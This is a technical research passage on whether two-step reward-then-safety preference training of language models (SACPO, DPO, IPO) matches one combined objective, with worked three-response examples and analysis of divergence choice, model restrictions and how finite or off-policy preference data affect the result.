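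$$\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(1 + \frac{r - \bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the reference model's average reward, provided that $\beta$ is large enough to keep every probability positive. The reward now enters through a linear factor instead of an exponential one. A safety step that starts from $\pi_1$ multiplies by a second linear factor, while a combined step uses a single factor for both scores:

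$$\text{chained: } \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(1 + \frac{r - \bar r}{\beta}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda (g - \tilde g)}{\beta}\right) \qquad \text{combined: } \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(1 + \frac{r - \bar r + \lambda (g - \bar g)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\bar g$ and $\tilde g$ are the average safety scores of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_1$. Multiplying out the chained formula produces a cross term, $\lambda (r - \bar r)(g - \tilde g)/\beta^2$, which the combined formula lacks. As $\beta$ grows, the cross term shrinks as $1/\beta^2$ and the other terms only as $1/\beta$, so the two policies nearly agree when the penalty is strong and training changes little.

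They differ greatly in the three-response example, where A is helpful but harmful, B is helpful and safe, and C is a refusal. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C for $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

| Penalty | One combined step | Reward, then safety | Safety, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.238, 0.571, 0.190 | 0.238, 0.571, 0.190 | 0.238, 0.571, 0.190 |
| Half chi-squared | 0.223, 0.550, 0.228 | 0.345, 0.605, 0.050 | 0, 0.766, 0.234 |

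With the chi-squared penalty, the harmful answer A ends with a probability of about a third if the reward step comes first, and zero if the safety step comes first. In the safety step, the linear factor for A would be negative, so the optimum sets A's probability to zero. The reward step cannot restore A, because the penalty for giving any probability to a response that its reference excludes is infinite.

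No other smooth f-divergence does better. Let $u$ and $v$ be the factors by which the two steps multiply a response's probability. If all probabilities stay positive, the optimum of each step sets $f'$ of its factor equal to the score divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for the prompt. The chained and combined policies can then agree only if

$$f'(uv) = f'(u) + f'(v) + \text{constant}$$

for every response. A response that both steps leave unchanged has $u = v = 1$, which fixes the constant at $-f'(1)$. So $f'(t) - f'(1)$ has to turn products into sums, and the only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm. They lead back to the KL divergence. Within this family, then, Wachi and colleagues are right that the equality needs the reverse KL penalty.

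Outside the family they are not. The objective-level proof, which shows that the combined and second-step objectives differ by a constant, works for any Bregman divergence. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, define this second family through a convex function $G$ of the whole distribution:

$$D^G(\pi; \pi_{\text{ref}}) = G(\pi) - G(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \langle \nabla G(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\, \pi - \pi_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

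This is the gap between $G$ and its tangent at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose that the reward step has an interior optimum $\pi_1$, meaning one that gives every response positive probability. Then the gradient of the objective has to be the same for all responses, so $\nabla G(\pi_1) - \nabla G(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant. In the difference between two Bregman divergences with the same first argument, $G(\pi)$ cancels and only a linear term in $\pi$ is left:

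$$D^G(\pi; \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D^G(\pi; \pi_1) = \langle \nabla G(\pi_1) - \nabla G(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\, \pi \rangle + \text{constant} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and adding $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$ gives the same result as under KL. No exponential appears anywhere in the argument.

Half the squared distance, $\tfrac12 \sum_y (\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}})^2$, is a simple case. Each step adds the score divided by $\beta$ to the probabilities and subtracts a constant so that they still sum to one. Additions commute, so the steps can come in either order. In the example with $\beta = 10$, the combined step and the chain both end at 0.431, 0.369 and 0.200.

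The equality requires the interior condition. With $\beta = 1$, the reward step already pushes the probability of the refusal C to zero. The two-step chain then ends at probabilities of 0, 0.527 and 0.473, while the combined step ends at 0, 0.897 and 0.103. They differ because C's probability is zero whether its reward was slightly too low or far too low, so the second step's reference doesn't contain that information. Language models cannot realistically meet the condition. A response with reference probability $10^{-50}$ and a reward one point below the plain average over responses would need a $\beta$ above $10^{50}$ to keep a positive probability, and with $\beta$ that large, training would change almost nothing.

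Jiao and colleagues prove that KL is, up to a positive factor, the only divergence that is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence. Earlier proofs covered three or more possible outcomes, and theirs also covers two. So among f-divergences, which depend on the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, only KL permits exact chaining through the Bregman argument. With a KL penalty, the optimum is interior when the scores are finite and the reference gives every response positive probability.

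Bec, Le Corre and Garivier (2026), in *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction*, identify another property that distinguishes KL. They reconstruct an unknown distribution from a few of its averages by taking the distribution closest to a reference that has those averages. With KL, the reconstruction is also the best approximation to the unknown distribution among all the distributions the method can produce. They prove that no other f-divergence with a twice continuously differentiable $f$ has this property, whichever averages one chooses.

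### Responses that the first step removes

Even under KL, the safety step can only multiply probabilities. If the model from the first step assigns zero probability to a response, that probability stays zero for any finite safety score.

A zero probability after the reward step does no harm if the combined step would also give zero. For example, a filter that forbids certain responses in the reward step acts like a reward of minus infinity, so the combined step would exclude them too. The equality fails when the trained model loses a response that the exact tilt $\pi_r$ would have kept. If the first step in the example wrongly removes the refusal, C, and leaves A and B in the correct proportion, at 0.769 and 0.231, the safety step ends at 0.294 for A and 0.706 for B. C, which should have had 0.190, has zero. If the first step had left only A, no safety weight could make the model safe on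 that prompt.

A language model normally gives every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare unless the developer masks tokens. But very small probabilities cause almost the same problem. If the trained model makes the refusal C a million times too rare relative to B, the safety step can only correct this by giving C a lead over B of $(\beta/\lambda) \ln 10^6$, or about 6.9 points in the example. Safety annotators would have to prefer C in 99.9% of comparisons, even though B is just as safe. Limited data can produce such errors even when the model gives every response positive probability.

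### Models that cannot represent every policy

The objective-level proof showed that the equality still holds when the model is restricted in the second step, provided $\pi_r$ is exact. However, a restricted model has to trade prompts off against each other, so the second step matches the combined step only if both give the prompts the same weights. An unrestricted model does not need this condition because it can reach the best policy for each prompt separately.

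A restriction in the first step is more serious. The model it produces, $\hat\pi_r$, is then the best available approximation to $\pi_r$, and the error becomes part of the next reference. Whatever $\hat\pi_r$ is, the exact second step finds the optimum for

$$\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda\, g(x,y),$$

that is, for the implicit reward of the first model plus the weighted safety score. The true reward no longer appears.

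For one kind of restriction the error does no damage. Suppose that linear equations in the response probabilities define the set of available policies, and that both steps use the same set. An identity that Bec and colleagues call Pythagorean then gives, for every policy $\pi$ in the set,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_r) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_r \,\|\, \pi_r),$$

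as long as $\hat\pi_r$ gives every response positive probability. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so replacing $\pi_r$ with $\hat\pi_r$ as the reference changes the objective only by a constant. In the example, take a model that can never change the ratio of A to B from its original 5 to 3. This is a linear equation, and the chain and the combined step both end at 0.482, 0.289 and 0.229.

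Neural networks do not form such a set, because averaging the response probabilities of two networks generally gives a distribution that no network of the same size represents exactly. A model with a single adjustable number $\theta$ illustrates what can go wrong. It multiplies the reference probability of B by $e^\theta$ and that of A by $e^{-\theta}$, leaves that of C unchanged, and then normalizes.

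| Training | $\theta$ | A: harmful | B: helpful, safe | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined step | 0.693 | 0.238 | 0.571 | 0.190 |
| Reward step alone | −0.517 | 0.689 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| Safety step after it | 0.475 | 0.313 | 0.486 | 0.201 |

The combined step reaches the exact optimum, which halves A and doubles B, because the model can do this with $\theta = \ln 2$. The optimum for the reward alone raises both A and B, which this model cannot do. Its best compromise raises A and lowers B, so the implicit reward ranks B below the refusal. The safety step corrects part of this, but its penalty keeps the model near a reference that gives B too little weight. The harmful answer ends at 0.313, even though both runs found the best policy available to them.

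So a model can be flexible enough for the combined objective but not for the first of the two steps. Wachi and colleagues suggest that limited representational ability and optimization error in DPO may explain why the order of the steps sometimes mattered in their experiments, but they did not test this hypothesis.

### Scores that depend on the policy

Theorem 1 takes $r$ and $g$ to be fixed functions of prompt and response. Wachi and colleagues also suggest a use that breaks this rule. Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied, so they propose the entropy of the policy as the second objective:

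$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Their formula for the corresponding score is $-\pi \log \pi$, which has an extra factor of $\pi$. Averaging over the policy's responses already supplies that factor, so the score has to be $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. With either formula, the score of a response changes as the policy changes.

The optimum for reward and entropy together, relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is

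$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; e^{r(x,y)/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

If the reward step comes first, the second step maximizes $\lambda H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. Its optimum is proportional to $\pi_r^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}$, which is the same policy, so the equality holds at the original strength $\beta$.

In the other order, the entropy step gives a model $\pi_H$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}$. A reward step at strength $\beta$ would multiply this by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is too much. Entropy and KL both contain the term $\pi \log \pi$, and together they make a stronger penalty:

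$$\lambda H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -(\beta + \lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_H) + \text{constant}$$

The reward step therefore needs strength $\beta + \lambda$. With $\beta = \lambda = 1$ in the example, the combined optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.537, 0.294 and 0.170. An entropy step followed by a reward step at strength 2 gives the same probabilities, but a reward step at strength 1 gives 0.647, 0.251 and 0.102.

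The objective-level proof requires only the first objective to be an average of fixed scores. The second can be of another kind, such as the entropy or a measure of how bad the worst one percent of responses are. A developer with one ordinary reward and one objective of another kind should therefore train on the reward first.

DPO could not carry out the entropy step, because no fixed set of preferences between responses can represent entropy. The exact optimum flattens the probabilities that $\pi_r$ assigns to whole responses. Sampling from $\pi_r$ at a higher temperature only approximates this optimum, because it flattens the distribution at each token separately.

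### Decisions in several steps

The theorem treats a whole response as one action. Reinforcement learning usually deals with a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove the equality for such sequences in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

In their problem an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives a reward $r$, pays a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and moves, possibly at random, to a new state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces later rewards and penalties. (Their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty strength here.) Let $V(s)$ be the best penalized return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the best return after taking action $a$ there. Then

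$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad \pi_r(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy is again a tilt, but each action's score is its long-term value and not its immediate reward.

Suppose the reward changes from $r$ to $\tilde r$. Their Theorem 1 uses an auxiliary problem with reward $\tilde r - r$ and the old optimal policy $\pi_r$ as its reference. The optimal policy of this problem is also optimal for $\tilde r$ with the original reference, and the new optimal values are the sums of the old and auxiliary ones. When $\tilde r = r + \lambda g$, the auxiliary reward is $\lambda g$, so the auxiliary problem is the safety step.

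Adamczyk and colleagues prove this by induction over repeated updates of the value functions. A shorter explanation uses potential-based reward shaping, which they trace to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. This technique adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at every step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole sequence, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the first state. This remaining term is the same for all policies, so it cannot change which one is best. Adamczyk and colleagues show that the best policy also stays the same when the penalty is included.

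Rearranging the formula for $\pi_r$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

Measuring drift from $\pi_r$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ adds exactly this quantity to the objective at each step. It consists of the old reward and a shaping term with $\Phi = V$. The safety step with reference $\pi_r$ is therefore the combined problem with a shaping term that doesn't change the optimal policy.

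For text, the state is the prompt with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. There is usually no discounting. The theorem assumes $\gamma < 1$ to keep infinite sums finite, which is unnecessary for a response of limited length. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response, so the total penalty equals the whole-response penalty. At the start of the response, $V$ equals $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, the constant by which the two objectives differed in the single-step proof. Two-step training therefore has the same target with a per-token penalty as with a whole-response penalty.

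The multi-step theorem also applies when a model uses a search engine or runs code, and so receives text that it did not write. Training the model can't change the probabilities of that text, so the optimum need not be an exponential tilt of the whole exchange. The equality still holds because the value function already averages over what the environment may return. But the environment has to stay the same in both steps. If the tools behave differently in the second step, a further theorem by Adamczyk and colleagues corrects for the difference by giving each action an extra reward equal to the discounted change in the expected value of the next state. A developer who has only the finished model $\pi_r$ does not know those values.

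### Why separately trained models do not combine as easily

Another approach is to train one model for reward and another for safety, both from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and combine them afterwards. Combining the probabilities of whole responses is exact, since $\pi_r\,\pi_{\lambda g}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $\pi_{r+\lambda g}$. Combining next-token probabilities gives only an approximation, as with the averaged models in P-SACPO.

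Suppose that answers A and B both begin with "Sure" and the refusal C begins with "Sorry". The reward-aligned model $\pi_r$ gives "Sure" odds of 13 to 1. How safe this opening is depends on what follows it. In a chained safety step, the continuation comes from $\pi_r$ and leads to the harmful answer A 77% of the time, so the safety factor $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$ averages 0.327 after "Sure". This reduces the odds to 4.25 to 1, as the exact combined policy requires. For a safety model trained from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the factor is averaged over the original continuations, which are harmful 62.5% of the time, and comes to 0.453. The combined model then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.251, 0.603 and 0.145. It refuses less often than it should because "Sure" in effect gets credit for both the high reward of A and the safety of B.

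Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, bound this kind of error. They average the $Q$-functions of two separately trained policies to approximate the optimum for the average of the two rewards. The estimate is never too low, and it is too high by at most an amount that depends on how much the two policies disagree in the states that may follow, which is small where they agree.

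The approximation can be good enough in practice. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to make a robot arm stack Lego blocks and another to make it avoid an obstacle, then ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still succeeded in 30% of the runs, while the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The combined policy succeeded in all ten runs. But a policy can complete a task with a clear success criterion despite small errors in action probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about whether a combined language model would refuse at the right rate.

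Adamczyk and colleagues remove the error by training a correction to the combined $Q$-function. Learning the correction is itself a penalized reinforcement learning problem, with the combined policy as its reference. In one of their small mazes, the correction converged much faster than a value function learned from scratch. The procedure is exact because, like the chain, it includes a second round of training.

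Adamczyk and colleagues credit Emanuel Todorov with introducing task composition in this setting in 2009. Haarnoja and colleagues describe that work as combining rewards through a soft maximum. Tilting a policy by a soft maximum of two rewards gives a weighted average of the two tilted policies, so the agent does one task or the other. A safety step has to use the sum of the scores, because each answer has to be both helpful and safe.

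The closest precursor of two-step alignment started from a finished policy. In 2023, Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Residual Q-Learning*, considered how to customize a policy that had learned by imitation. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) summarizes the aim as finding the best policy for $\omega r + r_R$, where $r_R$ is an added reward and $\omega$ a weight on the old one, without knowing $r$. The method learns only the residual, the new $Q$-function minus $\omega$ times the old. In the form given by *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the new policy is

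$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)^{\omega}\; e^{Q_R(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q_R$ is the residual and $\alpha$ the weight on entropy, which takes the place of the KL penalty. With $\omega = 1$, this is a second step that uses the old policy as its reference. *MEReQ* (2024), which infers the added reward from a human's interventions, also allows the entropy weight to change from $\alpha$ to $\hat\alpha$. The old policy then enters with exponent $\alpha/\hat\alpha$, the same kind of flattening as in the entropy example.

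The old policy does not have to come from reinforcement learning. Adamczyk and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward. The second step can therefore start from a model trained by imitation, or from a language model with undocumented training, and still exactly equal training for reward and safety together. The reward in that equality is the one for which the starting model is optimal, which may not be the one its developers intended.

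## What finite and off-policy preference data do to the equality

Developers never observe the true reward $r$ or safety score $g$. Training estimates both from a limited number of comparisons, often between responses that another model wrote.

### What survives estimation

Suppose that DPO fits the data perfectly. The first step then encodes an estimate $\hat r$ of the reward, and the second an estimate $\hat g$ of the safety score, each up to a constant per prompt. The proof of the equality never required the scores to be correct, so the chain ends at

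$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) + \lambda\, \hat g(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

the exact optimum for the estimated combined reward. A developer could instead fit separate reward and safety models to the same two datasets and train once on their weighted sum. If those models arrive at the same estimates, the result is the same policy. Having little data is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer one step to two.

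However, the chain no longer matches the true optimum $\pi_{r+\lambda g}$. It also differs from a model trained in one run on pooled data whose labels follow the combined reward, because those labels carry different noise. In the three-response example, A is helpful but harmful, B is helpful and safe, C is a refusal, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. With 100 reward comparisons and 100 safety comparisons of A and B, the chain's log-ratio between B and A has a standard error of about 0.50 under the usual large-sample approximation. A single run on 200 comparisons ranked by the combined reward would have a standard error of about 0.18. Most of the chain's error comes from the safety score, because the chain multiplies that error by $\lambda$.

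### How errors in the scores grow

Write $e_r = \hat r - r$ and $e_g = \hat g - g$ for the errors. Dividing the two tilts gives

$$\log \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{r+\lambda g}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e_r(x,y) + \lambda\, e_g(x,y)}{\beta} - \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. An error that differs between responses changes their relative probabilities exponentially. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating one response's reward by 0.1 relative to another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e \approx 2.7$. The same error in the safety score multiplies it by $e^\lambda$. At the weakest second-step penalty mentioned so far, $\beta/\lambda = 0.01$, that factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

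Wachi and colleagues turn this into two bounds on SACPO. They assume that the true scores are linear in a known feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ of length at most 1, with weight vectors of length at most $B$, and that the estimates have the same form. For a dataset of pairs, they measure how much the comparisons reveal about a response by

$$U(x,y) = \sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x,y)}, \qquad \Sigma = \kappa I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)^\top,$$

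with a small positive constant $\kappa$. With high probability, the error of each estimated score is at most $\alpha\, U$, where $\alpha$ grows with the number of features and with $B$. $U$ shrinks as the dataset gains pairs that differ in the relevant features. If each response in the example has its own feature and the safety pairs compare only A and B, then $U$ for the refusal C stays at $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ however many pairs annotators label.

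Let $U_r$ and $U_g$ be the values of $U$ for the two datasets and $\hat\lambda$ the weight that the developer uses. The total uncertainty is

$$\Gamma_c(x,y) = \alpha\,\big(U_r(x,y) + c\, U_g(x,y)\big) + |c - \hat\lambda|\, B.$$

Theorem 2 bounds the loss in the penalized reward $R$ relative to the constrained optimum $\pi^\star$:

$$R(\pi^\star) - R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; -\lambda^\star b + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\Gamma_0\, e^{2\Gamma_{\lambda^\star}/\beta}\right] + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[e^{\Gamma_{\lambda^\star}/\beta}\right].$$

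Theorem 3 applies when the trained policy meets the threshold $b$ according to the estimated safety score. Its true average safety then falls short of $b$ by at most

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[U_g\, e^{2\Gamma_{\lambda^\star}/\beta}\right].$$

Both bounds contain the factor $e^{2\Gamma/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 7.4 for $\Gamma = 0.1$ and about 22,000 for $\Gamma = 0.5$, where the bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. Since $U$ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of well-chosen pairs, reducing $\Gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 25 times as much data.

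The optimality bound is also loose with unlimited data and the right weight. Every $\alpha U$ then vanishes and $\hat\pi$ equals $\pi^\star$, so the true loss is zero. But $\Gamma_0$ still contains $\hat\lambda B$, so the bound tends to $\lambda^\star (B - b)$, which is at least 3.3 in the example. Both theorems also assume perfect optimization, since the policy analysed is the exact tilt by $\hat r + \hat\lambda \hat g$.

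The exponential factor comes partly from the proof, which replaces averages over the trained policy's responses with averages over those of $\pi^\star$. Simpler bounds hold without that replacement. If the estimated combined reward is within $\Gamma$ of the true one for every response, the chain loses at most $2\Gamma$ on the combined objective. If the policy meets the threshold on $\hat g$, its true shortfall is at most the average error of $\hat g$ on the policy's own responses. The second bound is useful in practice because a developer can sample from the finished model and have annotators check the estimated scores on those responses.

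### Pairs that always go one way

Small samples can also make the estimates infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses where annotators always prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite reward gap gives a preference probability of one. The optimal policy then gives the second response zero probability, however strong the penalty is.

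This can happen even when annotators don't always prefer the same answer. In the example, they prefer the harmful answer A to the refusal C with probability 0.8, so five annotators all choose A about 33% of the time. The table gives the gap that DPO fits to five labels and the factor by which that gap multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

| Wins for A out of 5 | Fitted gap | Factor at $\beta = 10$ | Factor at $\beta = 1$ | Factor at $\beta = 0.1$ |
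|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 4 | 1.0 million |
| 5 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If a response wins four of five comparisons, the developer can use $\beta$ to choose how far the model moves, but if it wins all five, $\beta$ has no effect on the optimum. Preference datasets often contain just one label per pair, so every pair in them counts as unanimous.

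In a two-step chain, fitting the reward data can remove responses that the safety step needs. If C loses all its comparisons in the first step, DPO drives its probability towards zero, and the safety step cannot restore it. The second step has the same weakness, since $\beta/\lambda$ loses its effect just as $\beta$ does. B and C are equally safe in the example, so each is equally likely to win a safety comparison between them. If the data contain only one such comparison, fitting it exactly eliminates the loser, which is the helpful response half the time.

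Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, rule out infinite reward gaps by requiring each response to win at least one comparison against every other. No preference dataset meets this condition for all possible answers to a prompt. In practice, early stopping and parameters shared across many prompts keep the gaps finite. The final policy then depends on when training stopped as well as on $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem, because developers regularize that model and it underfits unanimous labels.

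Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. For each pair, IPO pushes the log-ratio between the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to the reference, towards the finite value $1/(2\beta)$. With two responses, a uniform reference and one response always preferred, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 0.1$, while DPO takes it to 1 in both cases. They also trained small policies over three responses, with one label per pair and a consistent ranking across the labels. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong.

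IPO steps can also be chained. IPO's optimum is an exponential tilt of the reference, where the score is a response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset. The tilts from two IPO steps therefore multiply as before, and the chain equals one step on a weighted sum of two win rates. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, a step with strength $\beta$ changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is still about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, but it is finite, so a step no longer drives any response's probability to zero. However, the chain no longer optimizes the original target, because win rates are not the scores $r$ and $g$, and they depend on which responses the dataset contains.

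### Who wrote the responses

Preference data are off-policy when the compared responses came from a model other than the one being trained. With unlimited data, this need not change the optimum. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can represent any policy, the DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward matches the true score difference for every pair in the data. Changing how often a pair appears changes the weight of its term in the loss, but the same policy minimizes every term. The optimum is therefore the exact tilt whichever model generated the data, as long as that model gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

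The result changes when some responses never appear. Suppose that the reward step was exact, so the second step starts from $\pi_r$, with probabilities 0.714, 0.214 and 0.071, but the safety pairs compare only A and B. With strength $\beta/\lambda = 0.5$, unlimited data determine that the ratio of B to A must rise eightfold, from 0.3 to 2.4. They determine nothing about C. For any refusal probability $c$ between 0 and 1, the policy

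$$\pi(A) = 0.294\,(1-c), \qquad \pi(B) = 0.706\,(1-c), \qquad \pi(C) = c$$

has the same, lowest possible DPO loss. The last column of the table gives the value of the second-step objective.

| A: harmful | B: helpful, safe | C: refusal | Second-step objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.294 | 0.706 | 0 | −1.19 |
| 0.273 | 0.655 | 0.071 | −1.04 |
| 0.238 | 0.571 | 0.190 | −0.98 |
| 0.147 | 0.353 | 0.500 | −1.22 |
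| 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.900 | −2.17 |

Only the middle row is the combined optimum. The policy that training reaches depends on the optimizer and the network. Starting from $\pi_r$, gradient descent on three independent logits lowers A's logit, raises B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The resulting probability of refusal is 0.077, well below the correct 0.190.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the same problem for IPO, using an example with three responses in which the data compare only two. They prove that the minimizer is unique when the data can contain exactly the responses that the reference can produce. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a related proof that, for the same learned reward, every policy that is optimal for PPO's objective also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize that loss are not optimal for PPO's objective. The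 paper identifies the narrow range of responses in preference datasets as the root cause.

When annotators disagree, DPO's result depends on which pairs of responses were sampled for comparison, however much data there is. Suppose half the annotators give three responses safety scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half see no difference between them. Each half follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the mixture does not. In the mixture, the log-odds of preferring the second response to the first are 0.80, and those of preferring the third to the second are also 0.80. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring the third to the first would then be 1.60, but in direct comparisons they are 1.05. DPO learns a gap near 1.60 between the first and third responses if the dataset mostly compares neighbouring pairs, and near 1.05 if it mostly compares the extremes.

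Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such mismatches by adding the log-odds around triangles of responses. The sums are all zero exactly when some score fits the preferences. They prove that larger networks can remove the error of approximating a score but not the error from this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues compare the best achievable average user utility with that of the trained policy. They find that for RLHF and DPO the worst-case ratio of the first to the second depends on how the developer samples the response pairs, and that it can be arbitrarily large if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

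### Coverage

A language model gives nearly every response some probability, so with unlimited data, missing responses would not be a problem. With real data, the result depends on how often the dataset contains the responses that matter. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) studies this through coverage conditions. The strongest, global coverage, requires that no policy give any response more than $C$ times its probability under the model that generated the data, which the paper takes to be the reference model.

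They prove that DPO needs global coverage and that online reinforcement learning needs less. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference produces only the first two. Suppose DPO sets the implicit rewards of both too low by 0.01. This shared error doesn't change the DPO loss, because it cancels in every pair. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities of the two responses are $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the correct values, and the remaining 9.5% can go to the third response. If it does, the KL divergence from the reference is infinite, and the penalized reward is minus infinity. At $\beta/\lambda = 0.01$, the same error would free 63% of the probability.

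Online reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and computes the KL penalty on those samples, so it penalizes a response that the reference never produces as soon as the policy samples it. Song and colleagues show that if the learned reward is at most $R'$ in size, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data then only need to cover policies within that distance of the reference. For both methods, the loss is at most proportional to the coverage constant times the root-mean-square reward error.

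For a language model, global coverage holds only in a formal sense. If some possible response has a probability of $10^{-50}$, then $C$ is at least $10^{50}$, and the bound for DPO is too loose to be useful. The smaller constant for reinforcement learning can also be huge, because a policy with a modest average divergence can still make individual responses exponentially more likely.

Song and colleagues also tested a partial repair called HyPO. It trains on the fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss and adds an explicit KL penalty, computed on fresh samples that need no labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its divergence from the reference was 49, compared with 69 for DPO.

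In a safety step, the extra penalty would have to use $\pi_r$ as its reference. It would limit drift from $\pi_r$ but could not supply missing information about safety. In the family of minimizers above, the policy with the smallest divergence from $\pi_r$ has a refusal probability of 0.113, while the correct value is 0.190. Finding that value requires knowing that C is as safe as B, which comparisons of A with B cannot show.

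### Why the second step is more exposed

The first step starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, and the reward pairs may well come from that model or a similar one. The second step starts from $\pi_r$, the model produced by the reward step, but the safety pairs usually aren't changed to match it. The public dataset that Wachi and colleagues used existed before either training step, so none of its responses came from their reward-aligned model.

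The shift can be large. Suppose the original model gives a certain style of answer once in 10,000 responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.69 over the other answers multiplies its odds by about a thousand, so $\pi_r$ gives it about 9% of the time. A set of 10,000 safety pairs would contain about two such answers if sampled from the original model and about 1,800 if sampled from $\pi_r$. If this style is sometimes harmful, a safety step trained on the original model's pairs has to correct behaviour that its data barely include, and it multiplies any error by $\lambda/\beta$.

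The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes evidence that DPO is sensitive to this kind of mismatch between a model's own outputs and its preference data. In the experiments it summarizes, repeated rounds of DPO on updated data worked better than one round on static data, but DPO still failed to improve performance on difficult code generation tasks.

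### Online and offline training compared

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the most careful early comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained 770-million-parameter models with the IPO loss on four public datasets, all relabelled by an 11-billion-parameter preference model that stood in for human judgement. The offline runs trained directly on the relabelled response pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh responses from the policy during training, so both methods drew on the same preference labels.

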